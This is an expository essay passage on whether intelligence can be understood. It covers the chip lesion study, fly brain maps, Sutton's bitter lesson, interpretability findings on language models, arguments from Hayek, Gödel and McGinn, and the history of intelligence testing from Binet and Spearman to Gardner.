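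Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights. But the researchers knew that these transistors did not directly control brightness. The average activity of whole regions of the chip rose and fell in rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the chip's work. Some findings were correct, such as identifying the chip's clock signal, but they revealed little about how the chip processes information.

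Even an accurate lesion study may explain very little. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined a neuropsychologist collecting a hundred computers that someone had hit with a hammer. Those with a faulty display have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display a picture, but she still doesn't know how the card makes one.

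### Whether the chip is a fair test

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who called the comparison between a chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading". Unlike a chip, a brain does not always respond to the same input in the same way. Brains have back-up circuits that can take over when others fail, and their connections change as they learn. They also evolved to do particular things, whereas the same chip can run many different programs.

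Sejnowski's last point is his strongest objection to the experiment. Evolution could have produced a circuit specialised for recognising faces, so specialisation is a reasonable explanation if damage to one part of the brain impairs only face recognition. It is not a reasonable explanation when damage to one part of the chip stops only Donkey Kong. But several of the other differences should make the chip easier to study than a brain. For instance, a brain's back-up circuits can hide what a damaged part normally does. Jonas and Kording also had complete data and could repeat any experiment exactly.

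Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the lesion test on something more like a brain, a small neural network that played Space Invaders. They produced the network using a process modelled on evolution. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing one particular unit, along with all 11 of its connections, had little effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. A researcher who removed whole units one at a time would have concluded that this one hardly mattered.

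The two researchers got a different answer by removing units in combination. For each unit, they measured how much the score changed when they removed it after removing various groups of other units, and averaged the results. By this measure, called the Shapley value in game theory, the apparently unimportant unit contributed most. Similar things happen in real brains, where a second lesion sometimes restores an ability that the first removed. So single lesions can mislead even without the differences that Sejnowski described, though better experiments can correct some of the mistakes.

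NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests another improvement, which is to stimulate small groups of parts and observe what happens. On a chip, one could learn what a transistor does, then a gate, then an adding circuit, and eventually the whole chip. But nobody knows what the brain's equivalent of an adding circuit is, or whether it has one. Jonas and Kording also thought better theories would have helped, since someone who knew the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

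### Wiring maps of the fly brain

The chip experiment depended on a complete wiring map, and neuroscientists now have comparable maps of a fruit fly. A map published in 2024 shows 139,255 neurons in a fly's brain and 50 million connections between them, according to Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal's brain*. In June 2026, a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a map that joined the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. In September, Google, the Janelia Research Campus and collaborators published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, called the largest brain map to date.

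These maps have already helped answer some questions about how flies work. The New York Times' *After a decade, scientists unveil fly brain in stunning detail* describes a computer simulation of the fly's brain that researchers built in the 2024 project. When they gave it simulated tastes, it produced the signals for sticking out the tongue. The map of the brain and nerve cord counts against the idea that a single command centre directs everything a fly does. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, circuits near a body part often control what it does. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that researchers compared male and female flies and traced differences in their behaviour to a small portion of their neurons.

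A map shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how they affect each other. Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip from its map because every transistor follows the same known rule. Neurons come in many types and behave less predictably, and their connections vary in strength and chemistry. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that researchers will need many more maps to learn how much individual flies differ. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as a fly's.

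Even a perfect simulation would not be an explanation. Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation of the chip, but they did not learn from it that the chip contained an adder.

### The bitter lesson

AI researchers used to face the same gap, because they wanted to write down how thinking works and put it in a program. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that over 70 years, more general methods that can use far more computing power had repeatedly overtaken this approach. In his account, researchers find it satisfying to build in their own knowledge of a problem, and doing so helps at first, but progress then levels off.

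Sutton's examples include chess, where many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game and were dismayed when a machine won by massive search. Go followed about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat those based on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, learned networks replaced methods based on finding edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

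Sutton's main reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Even an accurate theory of how people play chess might lose to a method that can use a thousand times as much computing, so such a loss isn't necessarily more evidence that people don't know how they think.

Sutton's history also leaves room for theory. Search and learning are ideas that somebody had to work out, and minimax is one of the best explanations of a mental task that we have. Sutton noted that modern vision networks still have some structure built in, such as convolution, which looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, traces this design to cells that researchers found in the visual cortex of cats. Sutton's claim, which is narrower than it first sounds, is that the contents of minds are endlessly complicated,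 so people should build in only methods for discovering them.

Language models show how little an engineer needs to specify. During training, a model gives each possible next word a probability. If it gave the correct word a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 0.7 when p is 0.5. The training program then works out, for each connection strength w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error E, and adjusts it accordingly:

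new w = old w − step size × ∂E/∂w

Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a model that can write essays, but the procedure doesn't show what the model's billions of connection strengths do.

### Whether building something means understanding it

Some scientists think a training procedure like this is the right kind of explanation. Lindsay describes their proposal that neuroscientists should largely give up looking for a simple account of the brain's computations and instead describe its architecture, what it learns to do well and the rule by which it learns. Their view is supported by the finding that networks trained only to recognise objects predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. Jonas and Kording also mention an engineer's standard, by which you understand part of a system if you can replace it with a synthetic part that does the same job.

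Critics reply that using a trained network to explain the brain replaces one black box with another. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. They knew which ingredients and temperatures worked, but they didn't understand fermentation. AI developers are in a similar position. They have shown that training a large network to predict text is enough to produce fluent writing, which many people had doubted. This rules out some theories about what fluent writing requires, but it doesn't explain how the network writes, let alone how a person does.

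To test whether someone understands a network, Lindsay suggests having them use their explanation to predict what will happen when they change something inside the network, then make the change. This is much easier with an artificial network than with a brain, because researchers can record and alter every unit. The test also protects researchers from accepting an explanation just because it is satisfying.

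Researchers have begun to pass this test with language models. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent Texas, an intermediate step not named in the sentence. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a mechanistic explanation of a small piece of reasoning, and the experiment could have proved it wrong. But the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

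Other results from 2025 were mixed. Google DeepMind's researchers reported that a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into meaningful parts was worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and they gave the tool lower priority. In November, OpenAI described small language models trained with most of their connections set to zero. Researchers could isolate compact circuits in these models, such as one that closes a quotation in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. But for a model of a given size, removing more connections made it easier to understand and less capable.

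A large model may not have a short explanation. If Anyone Builds It points out that the machinery behind a single behaviour might occur in a thousand places in the model. It compares understanding intelligence to understanding fire. We may never be able to predict which ember will fly off a burning log first, but we know what fire is and how to control it. Lindsay thinks it is reasonable to expect some description of a network shorter than a list of all its connection strengths and activity. She argues that if extensive work on artificial networks finds that simple descriptions are mostly out of reach, neuroscientists should treat that as a finding relevant to the brain.

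## Arguments that a mind cannot fully understand itself

Scientists can explain how a program chooses a chess move but not how a person plans a holiday. They may just need more time, but some people have argued that a mind can't fully understand itself even in principle.

### A brain too simple to understand itself

According to a popular saying, if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. Some people credit it to the biologist Lyall Watson. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who wrote that his father, Emerson M. Pugh, had used it around 1938. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the father as a physicist. Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* instead credits the IBM engineer Emerson W. Pugh, who was born in 1929 and would have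 been about nine in 1938. George Pugh's account seems to be the only evidence for the 1938 date.

As an argument, the saying goes like this:

1. A mind can understand only things that are simpler than itself.
2. No mind is simpler than itself.
3. So no mind can understand itself.

The saying gives no reason to believe the first premise, but the economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove it in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He thought that perceiving and explaining were both ways of classifying things, and that the brain explains a complicated event by using its own classes to build a model of the event. He measured an object's complexity by how many classes it belongs to, and a classifier's complexity by how many classes it can tell apart.

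Hayek argued that no brain can fully explain a brain as complex as itself, because a classifier is always more complex than what it classifies. For example, if a machine sorts fruit by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is ripe, each piece of fruit has at most 20 of these features, but the machine has to respond differently to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of them.

This compares two different things. The machine can record the features of a piece of fruit with 20 switches. Those switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, but there are also 1,048,576 possible kinds of fruit. The fruit and the machine's record are equally complex, whether we count features and switches or count possibilities. So the calculation doesn't show that a classifier can't deal with something as complex as itself.

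Hayek also gave the example of a calculating machine that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 ways to get 999,999,999 by adding two numbers, and many more ways to get other results, so the machine can't show how many different calculations it can do. But if we count only additions of two numbers, the total has just 18 digits, and the machine could show it in two halves.

A weaker version of Hayek's claim is still plausible. A brain probably can't keep a complete, up-to-date record of its own parts, because the record would take up the whole brain and leave nothing to read it with. But understanding something doesn't require such a record. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a car's differential, the gears that let its wheels turn at different speeds. Someone who understands a differential can predict how the gears will turn when they mesh properly, but not when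 a worn tooth will slip. A simulation of every atom might predict both, but nobody needs one to understand how a differential works.

Hayek accepted much of this. He distinguished explaining something in detail from explaining the principle on which it works. Physicists know how waves form, for example, but can't predict the exact shape of a wave at a particular place in the ocean. He thought people could understand the principle on which the brain works, and he tried to explain it in his book. He even thought a more complex brain, or a machine that people had built, might explain a human brain in detail.

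Hayek's limit also applies to one brain working alone, but scientists don't work like that. *The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett, 1991) points out that our brains probably can't grasp even long division without pencil and paper. Nobody keeps every part of an airliner in their head, but engineers can understand how the main parts fit together and look up the rest.

### Programs that contain their own description

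Man Without Qualities' *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020) quotes Hayek as calling the idea of the mind explaining itself "a logical contradiction". It can certainly seem like one. A complete description of a mind that knew the description would have to include the description, which would have to include itself, and so on forever. But consider this instruction:

> Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

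If you follow the instruction, you will write out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. Programmers can do the same thing in any ordinary programming language, and they call a program that prints its own text a quine. A quine's description of itself doesn't have to contain another description, because the program uses the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as something to copy. Cells do something similar with DNA, which they use as instructions for making proteins and also copy before they divide.

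In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, which implies that a program can obtain its own complete text and process it like any other text, for example by counting the letters. So a system can contain a complete description of its own rules. That doesn't mean it understands them, just as having a perfect wiring map of your brain wouldn't mean you understood your brain.

Predicting oneself is harder, as this argument shows:

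1. Suppose that a machine called Predictor can always work out how any machine will answer a yes-or-no question.
2. An engineer could then build a machine called Contrary with a copy of Predictor inside it. Contrary would use the copy to predict its own answer, then give the opposite answer.
3. Whatever Predictor worked out about Contrary would be wrong.
4. So Predictor can't exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. An example that shows why starts with a list of machines that each read a description of a machine and answer yes or no.

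| Machine | Reads about A | Reads about B | Reads about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **yes** | no | yes |
| B | no | **no** | yes |
| C | yes | yes | **no** |
| Contrary | no | yes | yes |

Contrary reverses the answers on the diagonal, which are in bold, so it differs from A when reading about A, from B when reading about B, and so on, however long the list is. Contrary therefore can't be on the list. But if Predictor existed, Contrary would be a machine, and a complete list of machines would have to include it. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no general procedure can determine which programs will ever finish running.

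Predictor can't get around this by running a copy of Contrary to see what it does. The copy would have to run Predictor, which would have to run another copy of Contrary, and so on, so none of them would ever give an answer.

People can also defy predictions. If a friend tells you you'll order the soup, you can order something else. But if she writes down her prediction and doesn't show you, she may well be right. Similarly, another machine could predict Contrary perfectly as long as Contrary had no access to the prediction. The argument also allows a system to predict itself most of the time, and people seldom try to prove their own predictions wrong.

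The best reply is that the argument is about prediction, not explanation. Nobody finds Contrary mysterious, since the second premise explains in two sentences how it works.

### What Gödel's theorems add

According to Man Without Qualities, Hayek thought the mind's inability to explain itself was a more general case of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel published two such theorems in 1931. They concern formal systems, which have fixed axioms and rules so precise that a machine could check every step of a proof. If a formal system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then:

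- there are statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove;
- it can't prove that it is consistent.

Gödel used numbers to encode statements and proofs, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about what the system can prove. He then constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If G had a proof, the system could check it and so also prove that G has one, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

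Gödel's theorems give Hayek very little support. Gödel's proof works only because a formal system can describe its own rules completely. The theorems are also about what follows from fixed axioms, whereas scientists can do experiments and change their assumptions. If a mind reasoned by fixed rules, the theorems would imply that it could not use those rules alone to prove that they never lead to a contradiction, but it could still know what the rules were.

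In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas went further, arguing that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. He reasoned that, for any consistent machine that proves theorems, a person can see that the machine's version of G is true, although the machine can't prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose developed this argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical understanding depends on physical processes that no computer could simulate. If he is right, a full explanation of the mind would require new physics.

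Hilary Putnam had already raised the main objection in 1960. People can see that G is true only if they know that the system is consistent. Otherwise, they can show only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. We have no proof that a system as complicated as a human mathematician is consistent, and mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves.

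C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't make them a superior kind of being.

Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that, given Gödel's theorems, we might be machines but be unable to find out which ones. This is the closest the debate comes to a limit on self-understanding, but the limit is narrow. A mind might be able to examine its own program and still be unable to prove both that the program was its own and that the program never led to mistakes.

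### Questions that a mind cannot answer

Another way to argue for limits is to compare people with animals. Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. *Cognitive Capacity*, a blog post about an interview with Chomsky, describes his example of a rat in a maze. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but not one where they must turn right only at prime-numbered branches (the second, third, fifth and so on). If rats have such limits, people presumably do too.

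Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), called this condition cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to something if the ways it has of forming concepts can't produce a grasp of it. He argued that people are closed to the explanation of consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience.
2. People can try to discover this property only by introspecting, by observing the brain, or by inferring it from what they observe.
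3. Introspection shows them their experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain.
4. Observation shows them things arranged in space, and inference from these leads only to more physical properties, none of which would explain consciousness.
5. So they can't grasp the property.

McGinn compared people to an imaginary creature that can form ideas only by copying what it senses. It could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder when heated, and wonder why, but it could never arrive at the idea of molecules. He thought even much more intelligent descendants of ours would be stuck on consciousness if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. He didn't think consciousness was supernatural, or even complicated. In June 2026 he confirmed the accuracy of Closer To Truth's *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery Mysterianism*, which describes the link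 between mind and brain as forever beyond human understanding.

But this argument is about consciousness, so one could accept it and still expect science to explain intelligence. McGinn himself wrote that people are good at understanding each other's actions in terms of beliefs and desires, and not entirely out of their depth with theories of language. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, credits Freud with separating the two issues by making it plausible that unconscious mental states explain behaviour. It adds that most cognitive scientists now think mental processes are rational because they are computations. A chess program can choose good moves whether or not it is conscious. McGinn's argument would extend to human intelligence only if some human abilities depended on consciousness in a way that no account of the computation could capture.

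Chomsky's mysteries include parts of intelligence. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, begins with Descartes's observation that people constantly say new things that suit their circumstances but aren't caused by them. McGinn notes Chomsky's earlier suggestion that the causes of behaviour might always be a mystery to us. People probably do have limits to what they can understand, but that doesn't tell us where those limits are. Language models also produce new sentences that usually suit the circumstances, and researchers can inspect and change what happens inside them. People may not talk in the same way, but it is now harder to believe that this kind of behaviour is beyond any mechanism we could study.

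One of Dennett's replies to McGinn concerns McGinn's example of monkeys, which can't understand what an electron is. Dennett pointed out that monkeys don't understand the question either, so they aren't baffled by it. He challenged McGinn to name a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer. The creature that can't conceive of molecules would qualify, but it is imaginary. McGinn's later essay *Interrogative Closure* introduces a separate term for questions that a mind can't even ask, but this distinction doesn't provide the example Dennett wanted.

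Dennett also argued that if people can understand every sentence of their language, they should be able to understand the sentences that best express the answer. This is less convincing, because people can follow the grammar of a sentence about quantum physics without knowing what it means.

McGinn thought an explanation of the mind would need a level of description between experience and the physical brain, and that people probably couldn't come up with one. Dennett's best reply was that cognitive scientists already had such a level, which describes the mind's software. This is the level we need to explain intelligence, and it is much the same as Marr's level of procedure. But McGinn could still ask about consciousness, and why running the software feels like anything.

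Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish being unable to find a true theory from being unable to make intuitive sense of it. Gravity shows the difference, and SelfAwarePatterns' *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) identifies it as Chomsky's main example of the limits of science. Newton's law correctly predicted the motion of the planets, and physicists kept it even though Newton himself thought it absurd that one object could pull another through empty space. Scientists might one day have a theory of intelligence that likewise makes accurate predictions but never makes intuitive sense.

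Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence, such as people's bewilderment about consciousness, shows at most that the true theory would not make intuitive sense. This is a fair criticism of his appeals to bewilderment, but it does not answer his claims about how people form concepts, which concern whether people could find the theory at all.

### Studying the thing one is using

*Intelligence Primer* (2025) blames the difficulty of describing intelligence on the fact that the researcher and the object of research are the same. It compares people to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall and take them for the whole world. The argument goes roughly as follows:

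1. To study something objectively, you have to look at it from outside.
2. People use their intelligence whenever they study anything, so they can't look at intelligence from outside.
3. So people can't study intelligence objectively.

The first premise is too strong. Eye doctors use their eyes to examine eyes, and one with blurred vision can find out by having a colleague test it. The important question is whether researchers can find their mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson had no special insight into why people choose what they do, but in the stocking study they could find the effect of position by counting how many people chose each pair.

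Also, people who study minds usually study other people's. A neuroscientist who records someone else's brain observes it from the outside, as an astronomer observes a star.

A mistake that everyone makes is harder to find, because colleagues who share it will not notice it in each other's work. People may also study the wrong things, such as concentrating on chess because it feels difficult and ignoring walking because it doesn't. This is a reason to study animals and machines as well as people.

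Unlike stars, people can also change their behaviour when they learn a theory about it. A shopper who has read about the stocking study might deliberately choose from the left and, like Contrary, make the prediction false. But researchers can study this effect too by comparing people who know about a theory with people who don't.

### The case that intelligence is intelligible

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can in principle understand intelligence. They first point out that scientists have often explained things that once seemed inexplicable. Their main example is life, which vitalists believed physics and chemistry could never explain. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were again accepting "something beyond mere gravitational, chemical, and physical forces". Fifty years later, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the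 structure of DNA, and biologists went on to explain how cells use it to make proteins and pass on traits.

The history of vitalism is a good reason not to conclude that something is inexplicable just because it seems mysterious. But lists of solved mysteries leave out the unsolved ones, so we can't use them to estimate how often mysteries get solved. Some old problems also turned out to be impossible to solve. For over two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there isn't one. Past success in biology is not evidence against a proof like his or Turing's.

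The comparison with vitalism also does not refute McGinn, who rejected vitalism himself. He agreed that consciousness must have a natural explanation, as life does, and denied only that people could find it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the comparison fails for a different reason. Vitalists doubted that physical processes could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce, and their doubts went away once biologists explained how. Explaining what a brain does might still leave open why doing it feels like anything. The comparison works much better for intelligence, because explaining intelligence means explaining what a mind can do.

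Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is that intelligence is regular. An ancient observer could have guessed that fire had an explanation because it burned in much the same way in many places, unlike last week's lottery numbers, which follow no pattern. Intelligence appears in every human, and much the same genes produced brains that could make stone axes and, later, nuclear reactors. If every task needed its own specialised part of the brain, evolution would have had to produce a part for nuclear reactors before anyone could build one.

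This shows that human brains have some general abilities, but not how many or how simple they are. Brains may contain one powerful method of learning, or dozens of specialised parts that people can combine in new ways. Some of the regularity is also outside the brain. People with much the same genes as ours lived for over 100,000 years without building a reactor, and the engineers who eventually built one relied on writing, mathematics and earlier discoveries.

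The size of the human genome gives the argument some further support. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possibilities, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list each of the brain's perhaps 100 trillion connections, so the genes must contain more general instructions for growing a brain that can learn. But those instructions may be no easier to understand than the brain itself, and they work only inside a cell that can already read them.

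Their third argument is that there must be steps between neurons and behaviour for scientists to discover, as the repeated jokes of patients with amnesia suggest. Their fourth is that people have already worked out some things, such as how to weigh evidence and how to search for a good move. These successes disprove the claim that nobody can explain anything about intelligence. But a theory of how to weigh evidence perfectly doesn't explain how brains do it imperfectly, so it's hard to tell how much work is left.

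Yudkowsky and Soares also ask readers to imagine telling someone that scientists a million years from now will understand little more about intelligence than people did in 2025. That prediction sounds implausible, but it doesn't follow from the view that people can't fully understand their own minds. Scientists could keep learning for a million years without reaching a full understanding.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people can discover the general principles of intelligence, not that people will understand every detail of every mind. They accept that ChatGPT could still be hard to understand after decades of study. Hayek also thought people could discover the general principles, though he was pessimistic about the details.

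## How psychologists have disagreed about what intelligence is

Psychologists have been measuring intelligence since 1905 without agreeing on what it is, partly because they had a useful test before they had a theory.

### A practical test

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published that test in France. Its tasks increased in difficulty and included repeating a few digits and saying what a word means. One of Binet's concerns was child welfare. According to Crump Lab's *Intelligence testing*, institutions were taking in some normal children by mistake for lack of accurate tests. Binet also thought schools would waste resources on children who couldn't learn.

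For these purposes, the tasks only had to separate children who would cope at school from those who wouldn't. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, summarise Binet's view of intelligence as judging, comprehending and reasoning well. But the test could have sorted children just as well if he had been wrong.

### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman wanted to find out what different mental abilities had in common. In his 1904 paper, he ranked schoolchildren on several things that people might call intelligence, including exam results, their teachers' opinions and common sense, rather than assuming in advance what intelligence was. To rank the children of one village for common sense, he asked the oldest which of the others were sharpest outside school, then asked the second oldest before the two could agree on their answers. He also tested how well children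 could tell apart musical notes, shades and weights.

These are the correlations he found at a preparatory school for boys. "English" covers all the lessons taught in English, such as history, and "pitch" is the ability to tell notes apart.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | .83 | .78 | .70 | .66 | .63 |
| French | | .67 | .67 | .65 | .57 |
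| English | | | .64 | .54 | .51 |
| Mathematics | | | | .45 | .51 |
| Pitch | | | | | .40 |

Every correlation is positive, so boys who did well in one thing tended to do well in the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* notes that researchers have found it many times, in different cultures and populations.

Spearman's explanation was that every task draws on one general ability, which he later called g, and on something specific to that task:

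score = a × g + specific part

The number a is the test's loading, which is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. This makes it possible to work out the loadings from the correlations. For Classics, using the figures for French and English,

a² = (.83 × .78) / .67 ≈ .97

so the loading is about .98. The same method gives .84 for French and .79 for English. Music correlates with Classics at .63, so its loading should be .63 / .98, or about .64. The correlation between French and music should then be .84 × .64, or .54, and the correlation between English and music should be .51. The real figures were .57 and .51. The same predictions for mathematics are less accurate, coming out too low by about .07.

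Psychologists now do this with a computer, which finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the correlations at once. This is called factor analysis. They can then estimate a person's g by averaging their test scores, giving more weight to tests with higher loadings.

Spearman went further and claimed that general intelligence was the same as a general ability to tell sensations apart. In the village school, rankings for intelligence had an average correlation of only .38 with rankings for the senses, but both rankings were noisy. The intelligence rankings correlated with each other at .55 and the sensory rankings at .25. He corrected for the noise by dividing .38 by √(.55 × .25), which gives about 1, the highest possible correlation. This correction is very sensitive to its inputs. If the sensory rankings had correlated with each other at .40, the result would have been .81.

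Spearman did not discuss what g is in his 1904 paper. Science News' *Essence of g* reports that he had trouble defining exactly what g measured, though he thought it tapped "mental energy".

### Fourteen answers in 1921

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of 14 leading researchers in a symposium called *Intelligence and Its Measurement*. Edward Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking, Stephen Colvin with the capacity to learn, and Rudolf Pintner with the ability to adapt to new situations. Louis Thurstone thought intelligence combined holding back an instinctive response, imagining alternatives, and having the drive to act on the best one.

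Some of these definitions lead to different judgments about the same person. Someone who can analyse any problem but never acts on the answer would be intelligent by Terman's definition but would lack one of the three parts of intelligence in Thurstone's.

The contributors also disagreed with Spearman. Thorndike wrote that to assume the tests measured one power behind every intellectual task was to "fly directly in the face of all that is known". For example, he thought a 12-year-old boy's test score would predict fairly accurately how well the boy would learn from books, less accurately how well he would think about machines or crops, and perhaps less accurately still how well he would understand people. Colvin thought general intelligence was an average of many abilities.

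Psychologists also disagreed about what makes a test good. Thorndike judged a score by how well it predicted someone's performance on other intellectual tasks. Thurstone accepted any test that predicted what its users wanted to know, such as success in selling. He wasn't sure anyone had ever measured intelligence itself, and he thought administrators didn't need to. Terman warned against adding every test that improved a prediction. For example, a test of diligence might help predict school grades, but including it would make the score a worse measure of intelligence.

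### What Boring meant

Psychologists tested American soldiers during the First World War and concluded that the average adult had a mental age of about 14. Their conclusion caused a public row. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, argued that an intelligence test is not a measure like a ruler.

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote a sentence that people still quote: "Intelligence is what the tests test." In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, he called this a narrow definition to start from until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He also thought it would have been better if they had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence". Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, call the definition empty and circular, which it would be if Boring had meant it to be final.

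Boring then tried to extend the definition. Because different tests correlate, he concluded that they share a common factor, which he compared to power in physics. He compared a special ability to a machine that uses the power for a particular purpose. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, and Boring thought they had the knowledge and skill they needed but had probably taken longer to acquire them. He found the figure of 14 no more alarming than the fact that people stop growing taller at about 20, because it meant only that this one capacity stopped developing at 14.

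He made at least one mistake. He wrote that if an ability has a correlation of 60% with intelligence, we can think of it as roughly 60% intelligence and 40% something else. Spearman had already pointed out that one should square the correlation, which gives 36%.

The larger problem with Boring's starting point is that it gives no way to identify intelligence tests. Someone could write a quiz about football and call it an intelligence test. Boring's answer was to check whether a new test correlates with the existing ones, and he wouldn't accept a maze as a test of a rat's intelligence without such evidence. But this makes the definition depend on which tests psychologists happened to start with.

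### One ability or several

Thurstone later used factor analysis to argue that intelligence consists of several separate abilities. According to Urbina and Dillon, he found about twelve, and seven of them turned up repeatedly: verbal comprehension, word fluency, arithmetic, spatial visualisation, memory for associations, perceptual speed and general reasoning.

Thurstone and Spearman could disagree about this partly because the same correlations have more than one correct description. A town planner can locate a house by its distance north and east of the station, or by its distance along two diagonal streets. Similarly, a psychologist can describe a set of test scores using one broad factor and some narrow ones, or using several factors of similar breadth. Thurstone chose factors so that each test depended on as few of them as possible.

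But people who were good at one of Thurstone's abilities tended to be good at the others, so psychologists could extract g from those too. Spearman had accepted by 1927 that some groups of tests, such as those involving numbers, shared something besides g. Many psychologists eventually settled on a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow skills at the bottom.

Howard Gardner rejected this approach in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He argued for seven relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for understanding nature. He relied less on test scores than on evidence such as brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the rest. Thorndike (1920) had already made the general point that a person has varying amounts of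 different intelligences, and contrasted General Grant's skill at leading an army with his skill in business.

Gardner's critics replied that his intelligences are not very independent of one another. In 2006 Beth Visser and colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences. Tests of language, mathematics, space, nature and understanding others correlated substantially with g, while tests of bodily skill correlated much less. Gardner objected that the tests relied too heavily on language and logic. The objection is reasonable for some of the tests, but it leaves his theory without a measure that could show the independence he claimed.

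Among Spearman's schoolboys, music correlated more strongly with mathematics and Classics than with the ability to tell notes apart. But only 22 of the boys were taking music lessons, and with so few boys, a correlation of .40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.03 to .70. Spearman also noted that the school's best musician was far from the top in other subjects.

Part of this dispute is about words, because someone can agree with Gardner about every test result and still prefer to call musical ability a talent rather than an intelligence.

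### The experts try again

In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the 1921 exercise with 24 experts. Urbina and Dillon report that the editors needed 55 categories to classify the answers, and suggest that experts may have disagreed more than they did in 1921. Some chapter titles in *What Is Intelligence* (1986) reflect this disagreement. Lloyd Humphreys called his chapter "Describing the Elephant", and Earl Hunt chose "The Heffalump of Intelligence", after a creature that Winnie-the-Pooh tries to trap without knowing much about it.

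The contributors emphasised learning and adaptation, as those of 1921 had. Sternberg and Kaufman identify one new emphasis, metacognition, which they describe as the ability to understand and control oneself. If intelligence includes metacognition, more intelligent people by definition understand their own minds better, at least to some extent. But changing the definition wouldn't make people better at estimating their own intelligence.

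People outside psychology disagree too. Sternberg and Kaufman describe research in which Chewa adults in Zambia counted cooperativeness, obedience and social responsibility as important to intelligence. In San Jose, California, Latino parents emphasised social skills, while Asian parents, Anglo parents and teachers emphasised cognitive skills. The more a group's parents shared the teachers' idea of intelligence, the better that group's children did at school. This may show that teachers reward children who fit their idea of intelligence, but a comparison of a few groups can't rule out other explanations.

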